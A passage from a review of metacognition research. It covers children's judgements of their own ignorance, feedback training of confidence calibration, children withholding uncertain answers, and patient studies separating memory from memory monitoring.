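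*Escape From Metaignorance* (Rohwer, Kloo and Perner, 2012) compared this task with two easier ones in 92 children. In one, the experimenter hid a toy that the child had never seen. In the other, the child looked into the box before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, counting children as correct if they first claimed to know but then admitted to guessing.

| Age | Never saw the toy | Saw two possible toys | Saw what was in the box |
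|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 97 | 22 | 88 |
| 4 | 84 | 31 | 97 |
| 5 | 80 | 35 | 100 |
| 6 | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Even the youngest children could say whether they knew the answer in the easy tasks, but most children under six claimed to know which of two toys was in the box. Much of the sudden improvement at six came from the follow-up question, which showed that many of the older children could tell that their answer was a guess. Of the 40 children aged six and seven, 23 also claimed to know at first, but 21 of these then admitted at least once that they were guessing. Only 5 of the 45 younger children who heard the follow-up question admitted this.

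In *Metacognition of Ignorance*, Perner (2011) asked whether children have trouble with words such as "know" or are unaware of what they know. The children answered well in the easy tasks, which suggests that they understand "know" well enough to use it in simple cases. If they had wanted to seem clever, they would have claimed knowledge of toys they had never seen. If they had blurted out a name without thinking, they could have corrected themselves when asked whether they were guessing.

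Rohwer and colleagues considered two further explanations. Children might say they know when the risk of being wrong seems low, as it might with only two toys. Or they might say they know whenever a plausible answer comes easily to mind, which gives them a misleading "feeling of competence". In a second experiment, the researchers tested 101 children with sets of 2, 3, 5 and 10 toys. The chance of guessing wrong rose from 50% with two toys to 90% with ten, but children claimed to know about as often with ten as with two, which supports the second explanation. Ease is often a useful cue to knowledge, but it misleads whenever a plausible answer is easy to produce without evidence, as it nearly always is for a language model.

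Some children can recognise their own ignorance before the age of six. In a 1987 experiment that Rohwer and colleagues cite, only about 35% of four-year-olds wrongly claimed to know the colour of a hidden ball, and two studies from 1989 found that even three-year-olds could judge their ignorance correctly in similar tasks. Such large differences between similar experiments suggest that the task's setup matters as much as the child's age.

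### When somebody needs the answer

Children can be more careful when deciding whether to tell someone else. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) tested 18 three-year-olds and 18 four-year-olds on two tasks. In the first, a man sat behind a screen and wanted to know what was in a box. Each child could tell him or leave it to the experimenter. Children agreed to tell him on 63% of trials when they had seen the toy go in, on 47% when they knew only that it was one of two toys, and on 33% when they had no idea what it was.

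The same children then answered the usual question of whether they knew what was in the box. When the box held one of two toys, they did much worse on this question than they had with Max, when they had often declined to answer or shown that they were unsure. They also shrugged, tilted their heads and looked away more often with Max, but only the four-year-olds did so more when they knew less.

Declining to tell Max is an imperfect sign of ignorance. Children declined on more than a third of the trials when they knew the answer, so some may have been shy or uninterested. Every child also did the task with Max first, so an order effect is harder to rule out. Still, neither problem easily explains why results on the two tasks differed only when children had seen two possible toys.

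Lapidow, Killeen and Walker (2022), in *Learning to recognize uncertainty vs. recognizing uncertainty to learn*, also found a difference between children's actions and their reports. They showed four- and five-year-olds paper shapes behind clear, partly covered and fully covered windows. At first, 28 of 43 children rated themselves "very sure" what was behind the clear window, and 26 did so for the fully covered one, although their ratings improved after a surprising result. When the researchers instead let children choose a window to explore, the children's choices reflected the uncertainty from the start. However, children could make the same choices out of curiosity about covered things, without judging their own knowledge.

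One possible reason young children answer "Do you know?" poorly is that the question is strange coming from the person who hid the toy. She obviously knows the answer, and the child's reply has no consequences. Some psychologists go further and argue that people's ability to report their own uncertainty exists mainly for communicating and working with others. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) suggest that children may first discover that they can be wrong when other children disagree with them.

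Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, tested the social explanation in four studies with 195 German children. An experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a box and left the room. The child's partner, a second adult, had to name the animal to earn a sticker and asked the child for help. The child sat in front of a window that was either clear or too blurry for her to identify the animal. If she suggested an animal, the partner always named it. Before the test, the child and her partner had played together, and the child had learned that it was acceptable to admit she was unsure.

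| Study and age | Test | Admitted ignorance when partly ignorant | Admitted ignorance when they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, age 3 | Partner asks; any sign of uncertainty counts | 84% | 21% |
| 1a, age 5 | Same | 89% | 22% |
| 1b, age 3 | Partner asks; only an explicit "no" counts | 81% | 2% |
| 1b, age 5 | Same | 61% | 6% |
| 2, age 3 | As 1b, with a solid wall instead of the blurry window | 63% | 3% |
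| 3, age 3 | As 2, but the experimenter asks and there is no partner | 45% | 5% |

In Study 1a, the researchers tested 66 children and counted shrugs, "maybe" and attempts to peek as signs of uncertainty. These signs could not show that children explicitly judged themselves to be ignorant. In Study 1b, with 64 new children, the partner asked "Do you know which animal it is?" and the researchers counted only clear denials, such as "No" or a shake of the head. Three-year-olds admitted ignorance on 81% of trials where they couldn't identify the animal and on only 2% of trials where they could. Five-year-olds also made the distinction, but less sharply, which is surprising because this ability should improve with age.

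Most of the correct denials came in reply to the first question, so it is unlikely that children named an animal and then changed their answer because a second question made them assume it was wrong.

Studies 2 and 3 examined why the three-year-olds did so well. The blurry window might have helped by constantly reminding them that they couldn't see properly. When a solid wall replaced it for 32 new children, the rate of admitting ignorance fell from 81% to 63%. Study 3 then removed the partner, and its 33 children admitted ignorance on 45% of trials. That is still well above the 22% and 30% that Meyer and colleagues quote from earlier experiments by Rohwer and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, in which children also had no partner.

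The blurry window and the partner each seem to add about 18 percentage points, and something else about the new procedure seems to add roughly as much again. But the effects of the window and the partner were not statistically significant. With about 32 children in each study, the estimates are very imprecise, and the partner might make a large difference or none at all. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 35% to 100% in Study 2 and 7% to 76% in Study 3.

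Meyer and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the box's clear side and its other sides may have made it more obvious what a child could and couldn't know. Telling children that they may admit uncertainty could also have made them more willing to say "no", which would be a change in control rather than monitoring. A larger experiment could randomly assign children to a partner or an examiner, use the same box for everyone, and separately vary what children are told beforehand about admitting uncertainty.

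The cause of the result is unsettled, but the result still limits what one can conclude from failures on the older task. All three animals were familiar and easy to name, so children who relied only on how easily an answer came to mind should have claimed to know. In every version, including the one without a partner, three-year-olds admitted ignorance more often when they did not know the answer.

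### Knowledge of one's own mind or a response to difficulty

In *Metacognition* (2016), a commentary on the infant experiments, Gliga and Southgate set out the main objection to reading them as evidence of self-knowledge. An infant may behave differently because she doesn't remember where the toy is, without knowing that she doesn't remember. If she has no memory to guide her pointing, she may turn to her parent much as she would if she dropped a toy out of reach.

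They offer a similar explanation for the search times. An infant may start searching in the wrong box on impulse, remember the right location a moment later, and stop. She would then search for less time after a mistake even if she never judged her choice. The brain signal is not conclusive either, because researchers still debate whether it reflects awareness of errors even in adults. Infants may also feel uncertain and learn how to respond to the feeling without understanding that it concerns their own knowledge.

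Some of the infants who had no option to ask for help also turned to their parents, but Goupil and colleagues found that they did so no more often on difficult trials than on easy ones. This is the best evidence that turning to a parent is not an automatic result of having no memory to act on. Infants who had learned about the help option used it selectively. They probably did not learn to do so gradually during the test, because they had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and did not ask more often as the session went on. They could still have learned in training that asking helps when they feel uncertain, which is compatible with Gliga and Southgate's account.

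Other psychologists regard such behaviour as metacognition even if the child has no concept of knowledge. On this view, which Bernard and colleagues call procedural, the child senses how well she is doing from a feeling of ease or difficulty, which guides her next action. This view fits Nelson and Narens's feedback model.

Bernard and colleagues tested whether skipping pictures wisely requires an understanding of mental states by also giving the children false-belief tasks. In one, a character puts an object somewhere, another character moves it while she is away, and the child has to predict where she will look for it. If skipping did require this understanding, children who did well on these tasks should also have been better at skipping, but the correlation was only 0.08. Leckey and colleagues likewise found that three-year-olds' understanding of other minds did not predict how well they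 monitored their memory. But both studies relied on standard tests of that understanding, which might miss an earlier, unspoken form of it.

The two accounts differ partly over the word "metacognition", but they also make different predictions. A child who responds only to difficulty in finding an answer should fail when a wrong or unsupported answer comes easily, whereas a child who understands that knowledge needs a source, such as seeing, can still recognise her ignorance. In the first experiment by Rohwer and colleagues, among children who admitted they didn't know which toy was in the box, 84% of the older ones could explain at least once that they hadn't seen it go in, compared with a third of those under six.

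Meyer's Study 2 is better evidence of explicit self-knowledge than the more striking 81% in Study 1b, because the solid wall gave children no blurry image to struggle with. Yet a child could pass Study 2 with the rule "I didn't see it, so I don't know", which requires her to know how people learn things but not to inspect her own memory. The infants' hiding game does depend on the state of the infant's memory, but it doesn't require her to think about that memory.

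A stronger test would combine the two by letting children watch the hiding, waiting until some had forgotten, and then asking whether they knew. For infants, Gliga and Southgate propose checking whether those who choose the wrong location remember the right one only after they start searching. They also suggest a situation in which an infant has to consider whether someone else thinks she knows something, though they are unsure what this test would look like. Another approach would follow the same children over several years. If asking for help is an early form of explicit monitoring, infants who ask selectively should later be better at reporting what they don't know. Leckey and colleagues used this approach with two-year-olds, but measured where the children looked rather than when they asked for help.

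## Studies that try to improve children's judgement of their own knowledge

By the age of four or five, children are on average more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but they are far too confident in both. *Repeated Feedback Can Benefit Seven-Year-old’s Uncertainty Monitoring in a Memory Task* (Buehler, Ghetti and Roebers, 2025) cites experiments by Lipko and colleagues in which four- and five-year-olds predicted their scores on a memory test, took it, and remained overconfident when they repeated the task. Eight-year-olds became less overconfident with repetition, and adults often become underconfident after a single round of study and testing.

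Sensitivity also improves with age. Hembacher and Ghetti (2014), in *Don't Look at My Answer*, showed drawings to 81 children aged three to five, then asked them which of two drawings they had seen before and how sure they were. Winsor, Flowe and colleagues (2021), in *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative*, later used these data to calculate how often the children were right at each level of confidence. Three-year-olds were right about 84% of the time whether their confidence was low or high. Four-year-olds were right 68% of the time at low confidence and 86% at high confidence. For five-year-olds, the figures were 69% and 93% respectively.

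Later improvement seems to come mainly from how children judge their wrong answers. In another experiment that Winsor and colleagues reanalysed, children said whether they had already seen a number on an earlier card. When they were sure that they had, children aged four to seven were right 80% of the time and those aged eight and nine 82%. But when they were unsure, the younger children were still right 67% of the time and the older ones only 33%, so an observer could learn much more from the older children's doubts. *Children’s subjective uncertainty-driven sampling behaviour* describes a word-learning experiment in which five-year-olds got 31% of answers right and adults 81%. Yet the five-year-olds marked an average of only 1.9 answers as wrong, compared with 1.4 for the adults.

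The age at which children's confidence starts to predict their accuracy depends on the task. Winsor and colleagues showed 2,205 children aged 4 to 17 a video of a man and asked them to find him in a police line-up. Confidence was related to accuracy from the age of seven, but the relationship was weaker until the age of ten.

How much children improve also depends on the kind of judgement. In *Developmental Improvements and Persisting Difficulties in Children's Metacognitive Monitoring and Control Skills*, Bayard, van Loon and colleagues (2021) had 305 children aged about seven to ten learn the meanings of Japanese characters, then repeat the task with new characters a year later. The children became better at judging answers they had given and at withdrawing wrong ones, but not at predicting which characters they would remember. A comparison with 144 children who took the test only once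 suggested that the children judged their answers better because they were older, but withdrew wrong answers better because they knew the task. A training study therefore needs a comparison group, because children may improve by growing older or by taking the same kind of test twice.

### One skill or several

If judging one's own knowledge is a single skill, training it on picture memory should also help with arithmetic. *Learning with certainty in childhood*, by Baer and Kidd, reviews studies that compared how well children could tell when they were right on different tasks. Among children aged four to seven, those who were better at telling when they had picked the larger group of dots were also better at telling when they had picked the larger shape, but not when they had picked the happier face. Among children aged six to nine, those who were better at judging their answers on one of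 the three tasks were also better on the other two.

*Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring* (Urban and Urban, 2021) reports that other research puts the shift from separate skills to a general one later, between the ages of 8 and 15. The studies used different tasks, so there may be no single age for the shift. Correlations are also indirect evidence of a general skill, because a child who pays attention and uses the rating scale carefully will do well on every task even if she judges each kind of answer differently.

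A better test is to train the skill in one domain and measure it in another. In one experiment, training adults on judgements of brightness made their confidence better calibrated in a memory task, but a later study that corrected flaws in the method did not find this effect. Baer and Kidd expect training to help young children mostly in the domain where they are trained.

### The cues behind children's confidence

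The psychologist Asher Koriat argues that people infer how well they know something from cues such as how quickly and easily an answer comes to mind. A girl who has practised her times tables answers 6 × 4 at once, but hesitates between 54 and 56 for 7 × 8. If she notices the hesitation, she can lower her confidence without knowing which answer is right.

Adults' quick answers tend to be right more often than their slow ones, and children gradually come to rely on speed when judging their own answers. *The role of metacognitive experience* (Kolloff, Ger and Roebers, 2025) describes a study that followed eight- and ten-year-olds over two school years. The younger group's confidence came to depend more on how fast they had answered, until speed affected it about as much as it affected the older group's. Kolloff and colleagues suggest that lessons and tests give children practice at noticing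 which of their memories fail.

How quickly an answer comes is a poor guide to knowledge when people can answer easily without knowing, as in the partial-ignorance task. Past success can also be a poor guide. Baer and Kidd cite an experiment in which people learning to sort shapes into an unfamiliar category made a run of lucky guesses and became more confident than their later accuracy justified. Such learners may stop looking for the information that would correct them.

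Researchers disagree about why failing doesn't make young children less confident. Finn and Metcalfe, whose work Urban and Urban discuss, concluded from experiments that children aged eight to ten misremember how well they did before. If so, feedback should help by supplying the information they have lost. But young children may count effort or hope as a reason to expect success, or they may feel unsure and be reluctant to say so. In these cases, telling a child she was wrong gives her information she already has or will disregard.

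### Training with feedback

Experimenters have tried two kinds of feedback. With performance feedback, they tell a child whether her answer was right. With confidence feedback, they also tell her whether her confidence matched the result. For example, they might tell a child who answered wrongly that it was good she felt unsure.

In several earlier studies that Buehler and colleagues review, children rated their confidence in an answer, heard whether it was right, and then rated the same answer again. The second ratings were more accurate, but children could lower their confidence in a wrong answer simply because they believed the experimenter. To test whether children have become better at monitoring their own knowledge, researchers need to look at answers on which the children have had no feedback.

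Urban and Urban tested whether feedback makes preschoolers less overconfident in two experiments with children mostly aged five or six. Forty children completed number patterns and 59 completed patterns of objects. After each of 12 problems, the children rated how sure they were of their answer. Half then heard whether it was right, and all predicted how they would do on the next problem. Feedback made the predictions less overconfident in both experiments, and accounted for about 14% of the variation between children in how far their predictions exceeded their scores.

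In the first experiment, the change came largely from lower confidence. The two groups solved similar shares of the problems, 35% with feedback and 31% without, but predictions averaged 3.0 on a five-point scale with feedback and 3.7 without. In the second experiment, much of the apparent improvement in judgement may reflect better scores. Average predictions were almost the same, at 3.1 and 3.2, but the children with feedback solved 47% of the problems and the others solved 34%.

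Neither experiment showed that children had become better at spotting their errors. When they rated a wrong answer before being told it was wrong, children in the feedback groups were not reliably less confident than the others. However, they did give lower ratings after being told that their previous answer was wrong. Urban and Urban interpret this as anchoring, in which earlier information pulls later estimates towards it. On this view, the children relied more on the experimenter's last verdict than on their experience of the new problem. But the children got fewer than half the answers right, so a child who had just failed also had good reason to expect to fail again. That expectation is useful for calibration, though it doesn't help her tell her right answers from her wrong ones. The experiments did not test whether the effect would last without feedback or carry over to another kind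 of problem.

Buehler and colleagues ran a longer programme with 127 Swiss first-graders, whose average age was seven and a half. In six sessions of about 15 minutes, the children learned which animal eats which food, tried to pick the right food from four pictures, and rated their confidence. The researchers assigned children by classroom, with 51 receiving feedback on their confidence, 33 receiving feedback on their performance, and 43 in a control group that played attention games on the same tablets. The tests before and after training used Japanese characters instead of animals and a seven-point thermometer instead of four smiley faces, so children could not improve just by learning which face to press.

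Kolloff and colleagues used a similar method with 214 kindergarteners aged about six and a half, but doubled the number of sessions to twelve and assigned children to groups individually. The table shows the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, in thermometer points, before and after training.

| Study and group | Children | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buehler and colleagues, feedback on confidence | 51 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
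| Same, performance feedback | 33 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Same, control group | 43 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Kolloff and colleagues, feedback on confidence | 71 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Same, performance feedback | 71 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Same, control group | 72 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

In the study of first-graders, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers changed by 0.59 points more with feedback on confidence than in the control group, or about half a standard deviation. Performance feedback had no such effect. The children could not have widened the gap just by lowering all their ratings, but they could have done so by using more of the thermometer, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gain carried over to new pictures and a new scale, but the test was still a picture-matching task, so the study doesn't show whether it would transfer to arithmetic or reading.

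There are several reasons to treat the result cautiously. More than a third of the 0.59 points comes from a decline in the control group. The group that improved started with the smallest gap, so some of its improvement may be a return to the average. Only 11 classrooms took part, which makes it harder to separate the effect of training from differences between classes. The researchers found the effect with one statistical method (p = 0.026) but not with another they had planned in advance. Training did not improve the children's memory.

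Kolloff and colleagues found that neither kind of feedback had a reliable effect on the gap. It grew by only 0.10 points more with feedback on confidence than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overconfidence fell in all three groups, but the study's figures show that this had little to do with better judgement. Between the first test and the second, the share of characters that children recognised rose from 35% to 40%, while their average confidence barely changed, from the equivalent of about 69% to about 68%.

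The studies' results may differ partly because of the children's ages. First-graders have more experience of being tested, and an earlier study found that kindergarteners with a larger working memory benefited more from feedback on confidence. A six-year-old has to keep in mind her answer, her rating and the feedback on each. The source of the feedback may matter too. In that earlier study, an experimenter gave it face to face and children learned to detect more of their errors, although they still missed about 70% of them. Another possibility is that the true effect is small at both ages, since the positive result with first-graders was fragile.

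In the kindergarten study, response speed was a poor cue to learn from. Children were somewhat more confident when they answered quickly. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one, the correlation between response time and confidence was −0.12 before training and −0.17 afterwards. But response time's correlation with accuracy was only −0.05 at both tests, and in the second test right and wrong answers each took about 5.1 seconds on average, so even a child who used the cue perfectly would have gained very little. The trained children also began answering faster, so they may have learned to finish the task rather than to think about their answers.

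Performance feedback seems especially unlikely to improve sensitivity. A child who learns from feedback that she is often wrong has reason to be less confident in general, but she still has to work out what her wrong answers have in common. Adults have a similar difficulty. In a study by Haddara and Rahnev, cited by Buehler and colleagues, feedback reduced adults' bias in a visual task but did not change their sensitivity. Kolloff and colleagues suggest teaching the cue directly, for instance by telling a child that she is probably unsure because she took a long time and considered several answers. This could work on tasks where hesitation predicts errors.

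### Letting children withhold answers

Children can also submit fewer wrong answers without any training if they can choose which answers count. In Hembacher and Ghetti's experiment, children rated their confidence in their answers, then chose which ones the experimenter should look at for a possible reward. Four- and five-year-olds left out the answers they were least sure of, so the ones they submitted were more accurate.

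The three-year-olds were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Yet among their right answers, they too left out the ones they felt least sure of. Control and monitoring were therefore dissociated, since the children acted on their confidence (control) before it distinguished right answers from wrong ones (monitoring). A child who hands in wrong answers may be sensibly leaving out the answers they doubt, without being able to tell which are wrong.

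Monitoring can also develop before control. Selmeczy (2021) describes an experiment in which children aged six to ten could report when they vividly remembered something, but only the nine- and ten-year-olds used this to choose answers for a reward. Which comes first therefore depends on what the child has to judge and how she has to use that judgement.

Koriat, Goldsmith and colleagues (2001), in *The Credibility of Children's Testimony*, measured what school-age children gain and lose by withholding answers. They showed 160 Israeli children a five-minute slide show about a family whose cat climbs an electricity pole. The children then answered 30 questions, such as what colour the mother's dress was. Some had to answer every question. Others could skip questions, and won a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. Their prize depended on their total. A year later,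 80 other children from the same school played by a harsher rule, in which they lost all their points if they gave a single wrong answer.

The table gives their accuracy (out of the answers they reported) and quantity (out of all 30 questions) as percentages, with open and multiple-choice questions combined.

| Rule | Ages 7–9: accuracy | Ages 7–9: quantity | Ages 10–12: accuracy | Ages 10–12: quantity |
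|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer everything | 64 | 64 | 73 | 73 |
| May skip; an error costs one point | 77 | 59 | 84 | 67 |
| May skip; an error costs everything | 84 | 56 | 91 | 60 |

With the one-point penalty, accuracy rose by about 13 points while quantity fell by about 5, and both age groups benefited. Children skipped between six and seven questions on average. When they later had to answer these, they were right only 24% of the time, compared with 82% for the questions they had chosen to answer. They were therefore highly selective about what they skipped, and each lost fewer than two right answers by skipping too much. Under the game's scoring rules, their answers were worth about 14.5 points per child, while the children who had to answer everything would have earned about 11.

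The harsher rule made children skip ten questions instead of six or seven, so they raised their threshold for answering when the stakes were higher, but not nearly enough. Only 20 of the 80 children made no errors, and the other 60 would have lost all their points. A child who reported only a few answers she was certain of would have done better than most of them.

Younger children's reports were less accurate under every rule. They remembered less but answered about as many questions as the older children. Koriat and colleagues infer that the younger children had a lower threshold for answering, which is a difference in control. They may also have been worse at recognising their errors, but the experiment included no confidence ratings that could separate the two explanations.

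Skipping helped much less when memories had faded. The researchers tested 51 of the children again a year after the slide show. The children were right 38% of the time when they had to answer every question, and only 50% of the time on the questions they chose to answer when they could skip. The younger children's accuracy was 44%, below the 50% needed to break even, so on average they lost points by answering. Under the harsher rule, the two age groups together reached 65%, but they skipped almost 22 of the 30 questions. The children were willing to withhold answers but were no longer good at telling which ones were wrong.

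The prize may have mattered partly because it made declining to answer acceptable. Koriat and colleagues cite a study in which children aged four to ten gave fewer wrong answers to misleading questions when told they could say "I don't know". In another study, similar instructions produced more "don't know" answers but did not change the overall proportion of correct responses.

Feedback training and the option to withhold answers address different abilities, so the natural next step is to combine them. Because the first-graders in Buehler's study could not withdraw an answer or ask for help, the experiment could not show whether a wider gap in confidence would have led to better decisions. A follow-up could let trained and untrained children skip questions under the same penalty, then ask for the answers they skipped. If training had improved their monitoring, the trained children would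 withhold more wrong answers but no more right ones.

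## Patients in whom memory and monitoring come apart

Brain damage can impair a person's memory but leave her judgement of that memory intact, or do the reverse. Such cases help neuropsychologists work out which abilities depend on separate processes. This is hard with healthy people, because those who perform a task better also tend to judge their performance better.

In a single dissociation, a patient does badly on one task and normally on another. For example, a patient might recall few words from a list but accurately predict which ones she will recognise. Her injury may have damaged something required for recall but not for prediction. But recall may also just be harder, so a mild loss of general ability would affect it first.

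A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern, who recalls normally but predicts badly. If recall were just harder than prediction, nobody should fail at prediction alone. A double dissociation shows that each task needs something the other does not, but the two may still share most of their processes.

### Korsakoff's syndrome

Amnesia is a severe difficulty in learning new information. According to Schacter (1987), patients keep relatively normal intelligence and can still hold information in mind briefly. One cause is Korsakoff's syndrome, which results from chronic alcohol abuse and poor nutrition. People with the syndrome lose tissue in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and in the frontal lobes behind the forehead.

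In *Memory and metamemory* (1986), Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire tested whether amnesia also impairs the feeling of knowing. They compared patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, patients prescribed electroconvulsive therapy (a treatment for severe depression that can disturb memory), four people with amnesia from other causes, and control subjects. Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions, ranked those they couldn't answer by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer, and then took a recognition test on them. Ranking is a good test of sensitivity because people can't do well at it just by being modest about their memory in general.

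The patients with Korsakoff's syndrome ranked the questions less accurately than the control subjects, but the other amnesic patients did as well as the controls. A second experiment, which used newly learned sentences instead of general knowledge, gave the same result. Poor memory alone therefore does not impair the feeling of knowing. It also doesn't explain why the Korsakoff patients did worse than the other amnesic patients, because, as Fleming and Dolan note, the two groups had similar recognition scores. Damage to the frontal lobes is a more likely cause.

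Korsakoff's syndrome has much less effect on patients' confidence in answers they have already given. In *Long-Term Memory in Amnesia*, Shimamura and Squire (1988) had ten amnesic patients, six of them with Korsakoff's syndrome, read sentences such as "At the fair, Sarah lost her keys". An hour later, the patients tried to supply the last word of each sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were more confident when they were right, and this was as true of those with Korsakoff's syndrome as of the others.

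The experiment also shows that weak memory can look like poor monitoring. Healthy people tested after an hour recalled 63% of the words, compared with 30% for the patients, and their confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. But another healthy group, tested after one or two weeks, recalled only 21%, and their confidence was no better a guide than the patients'. If the researchers had compared the patients only with the first group, they might have concluded that amnesia impairs monitoring.

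In a second experiment, however, the patients were somewhat more confident in their wrong answers than healthy people were, though equally confident in their right ones. The patients had studied new sentences four times and recalled about as many words as the healthy group, who were tested after two weeks.

Shimamura and Squire suggest that the feeling of knowing requires more inference and a more elaborate search of memory than confidence in an answer does. It is less accurate than confidence even in healthy people. In *Building metamemorial knowledge over time*, 66 people predicted whether they would recognise faces and then, after choosing a face, rated their confidence in the choice. On a scale from 0 to 10, their predictions averaged 1.3 points higher for faces they got right than for faces they got wrong, while their later confidence averaged 2.6 points higher. A modest loss of general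 ability could therefore make the feeling of knowing useless while leaving confidence fairly accurate.

### Partial recall and familiarity

People may judge whether they know an answer they can't recall in several ways. They may have some direct sense that the memory exists, which was an early explanation of the feeling of knowing. They may retrieve part of the answer, such as the first letter of a name. Or they may find the question familiar and assume that they have learned the answer. *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bastin, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which familiarity comes first. If the question seems familiar enough, the person searches her memory, then uses how much she finds to judge how likely she is to know the answer.

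In *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) measured what people know about answers they can't recall. They asked Norwegian students 64 questions, such as which actor plays the main character in the TV series "Frasier". The students rated how likely they were to recognise the answer, then wrote down anything else they knew about it. Someone who couldn't name the actor might remember that he was balding or had also appeared in "Cheers". Later, the students chose each answer from four options. The analysis covered 25 students and included only the questions whose answers they hadn't recalled.

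The students' feeling of knowing was stronger when they could report one piece of partial knowledge than when they could report none, whether or not that piece was correct. Further correct pieces strengthened the feeling, but further incorrect ones did not. Earlier experiments by Koriat had found that the feeling grew with the total amount of partial knowledge, right or wrong. Both results mean that an incorrect piece can strengthen a person's feeling that they know an answer. It can also make them less likely to find it, since the students reported more incorrect pieces on questions where they later chose the wrong option.

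Overall, the students' feeling of knowing was only slightly informative, with an area under the curve of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The area was 0.59 when they had some correct partial knowledge of the answer and 0.51, close to chance, when they had none.

People can be falsely confident that they know an answer because the subject of the question is familiar. A woman who follows Australian politics may feel sure that she would recognise the name of the country's second prime minister because she has read so much about his successors. Norman and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that people use partial recall to decide that they know something, and unfamiliarity to decide that they don't. If so, people should find it hardest to notice their ignorance within subjects they know well. The children in the partial-ignorance task face a similar problem, because they have seen and named both toys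 that might be in the box.

When memory fails, a person may have little besides familiarity to rely on. Bastin and colleagues tested 44 older people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory that often precedes dementia, and followed them for four years, during which 23 developed Alzheimer's disease. At the start, everyone learned 20 pairs of words and tried to recall the second word of each pair from the first. When they couldn't, they predicted whether they would recognise it among five options, a judgement known as feeling of knowing. Those who later developed Alzheimer's disease were too optimistic, and their predictions were no better than chance. Yet their feeling of knowing was normal in a similar test of general knowledge.

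This pattern suggests that their monitoring still worked when there was something in memory to monitor. In an earlier study that Bastin and colleagues cite, patients with mild cognitive impairment who had poorer memory also had a less accurate feeling of knowing. But the patients who later developed Alzheimer's disease also did worse on tests of working memory and estimation, so they may have had trouble interpreting what they retrieved as well as retrieving it. Unlike these patients, people with Korsakoff's syndrome have an inaccurate feeling of knowing for general knowledge too, so a failure to store new memories is a less convincing explanation.

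### Damage to different parts of the frontal lobes

Fleming and Dolan review studies of people with frontal-lobe damage who do not have amnesia but judge their own memory inaccurately. These patients and the amnesic patients whose feeling of knowing is normal form a double dissociation between memory and monitoring. Monitoring is therefore unlikely to be just a by-product of good memory.

Different parts of the frontal lobes also seem to matter for different judgements. In one study in the review, damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the brain near the midline, made the feeling of knowing less accurate but left confidence judgements intact. The patients' memory was also worse, but this didn't fully account for the result. A second study avoided this difference in memory by matching patients and controls on recognition. Its patients had damage to the dorsal anterior cingulate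 cortex, also near the midline, and again only their feeling of knowing was less accurate.

The results of these two studies could still be due to the greater difficulty of predicting. But a third study found that problems with confidence judgements were mainly associated with damage to the outer sides of the frontal lobes. Fleming and Dolan conclude that predictions depend more on the middle of the prefrontal cortex and confidence in past answers more on its sides. This evidence is weaker than a double dissociation within one experiment, because the three studies tested different patients and may have differed in other ways.

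Even confidence judgements may not rely on a single mechanism. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested seven patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex, eleven with damage to the temporal lobes, which are important for memory, and 19 healthy people. In one task, participants decided which of two circles contained more dots. In the other, they studied lists of 50 words, then saw pairs of words and picked the one they had studied from each pair. They rated their confidence in every answer.

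The researchers adjusted the dots so that everyone got about two-thirds of those trials right, and they measured monitoring with the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which corrects for task performance. The averages were:

| Group | Judging dots | Judging memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal damage | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal-lobe damage | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The patients with prefrontal damage were much worse than healthy people at judging their answers about the dots, but roughly normal at judging their memory. Training one kind of judgement might therefore leave another unchanged, and the mixed results on transfer in adults suggest the same. But this is a single dissociation, and healthy people also scored lower with the dots, so those judgements may simply have been harder.

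The comparison with temporal-lobe patients is weaker evidence about memory than it might seem, because the patients did only slightly worse than healthy people on the experiment's own memory task. They did worse on a standard test of delayed recall, but in the experiment, after a minute's study, they picked the right word 73% of the time, compared with 76% for healthy people. The experiment therefore didn't test how well they could judge much weaker memories.

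It is also hard to tell which damaged tissue caused the problem. The prefrontal injuries averaged 98 cubic centimetres, but half were no larger than about 50, so a few very large ones raised the average. All of these patients had had surgery for tumours or epilepsy, which may have affected other parts of the brain. The group had only seven people, so one or two with unusually extensive damage could strongly affect the result.

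Experiments on monkeys can control the location of brain damage much better than studies of patients can. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) found that macaques' ability to judge their memory depended on an area on the upper side of the prefrontal cortex, but not on the orbitofrontal cortex above the eyes. It also describes two earlier studies in which researchers temporarily switched off parts of monkeys' brains and had the animals bet on their decisions. Those studies linked one prefrontal area to judging memories of objects the monkeys had seen, and another to awareness that they had not seen an object before. Recognising that something is new may therefore require more than finding no strong memory of it.

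### Memory and monitoring at different ages

Recall and monitoring can also develop at different rates in people without brain damage. Studies of schoolchildren have found that recall improves with age while the accuracy of judgements of learning changes little. When Bayard and colleagues tested children a year apart, the children's predictions did not improve either.

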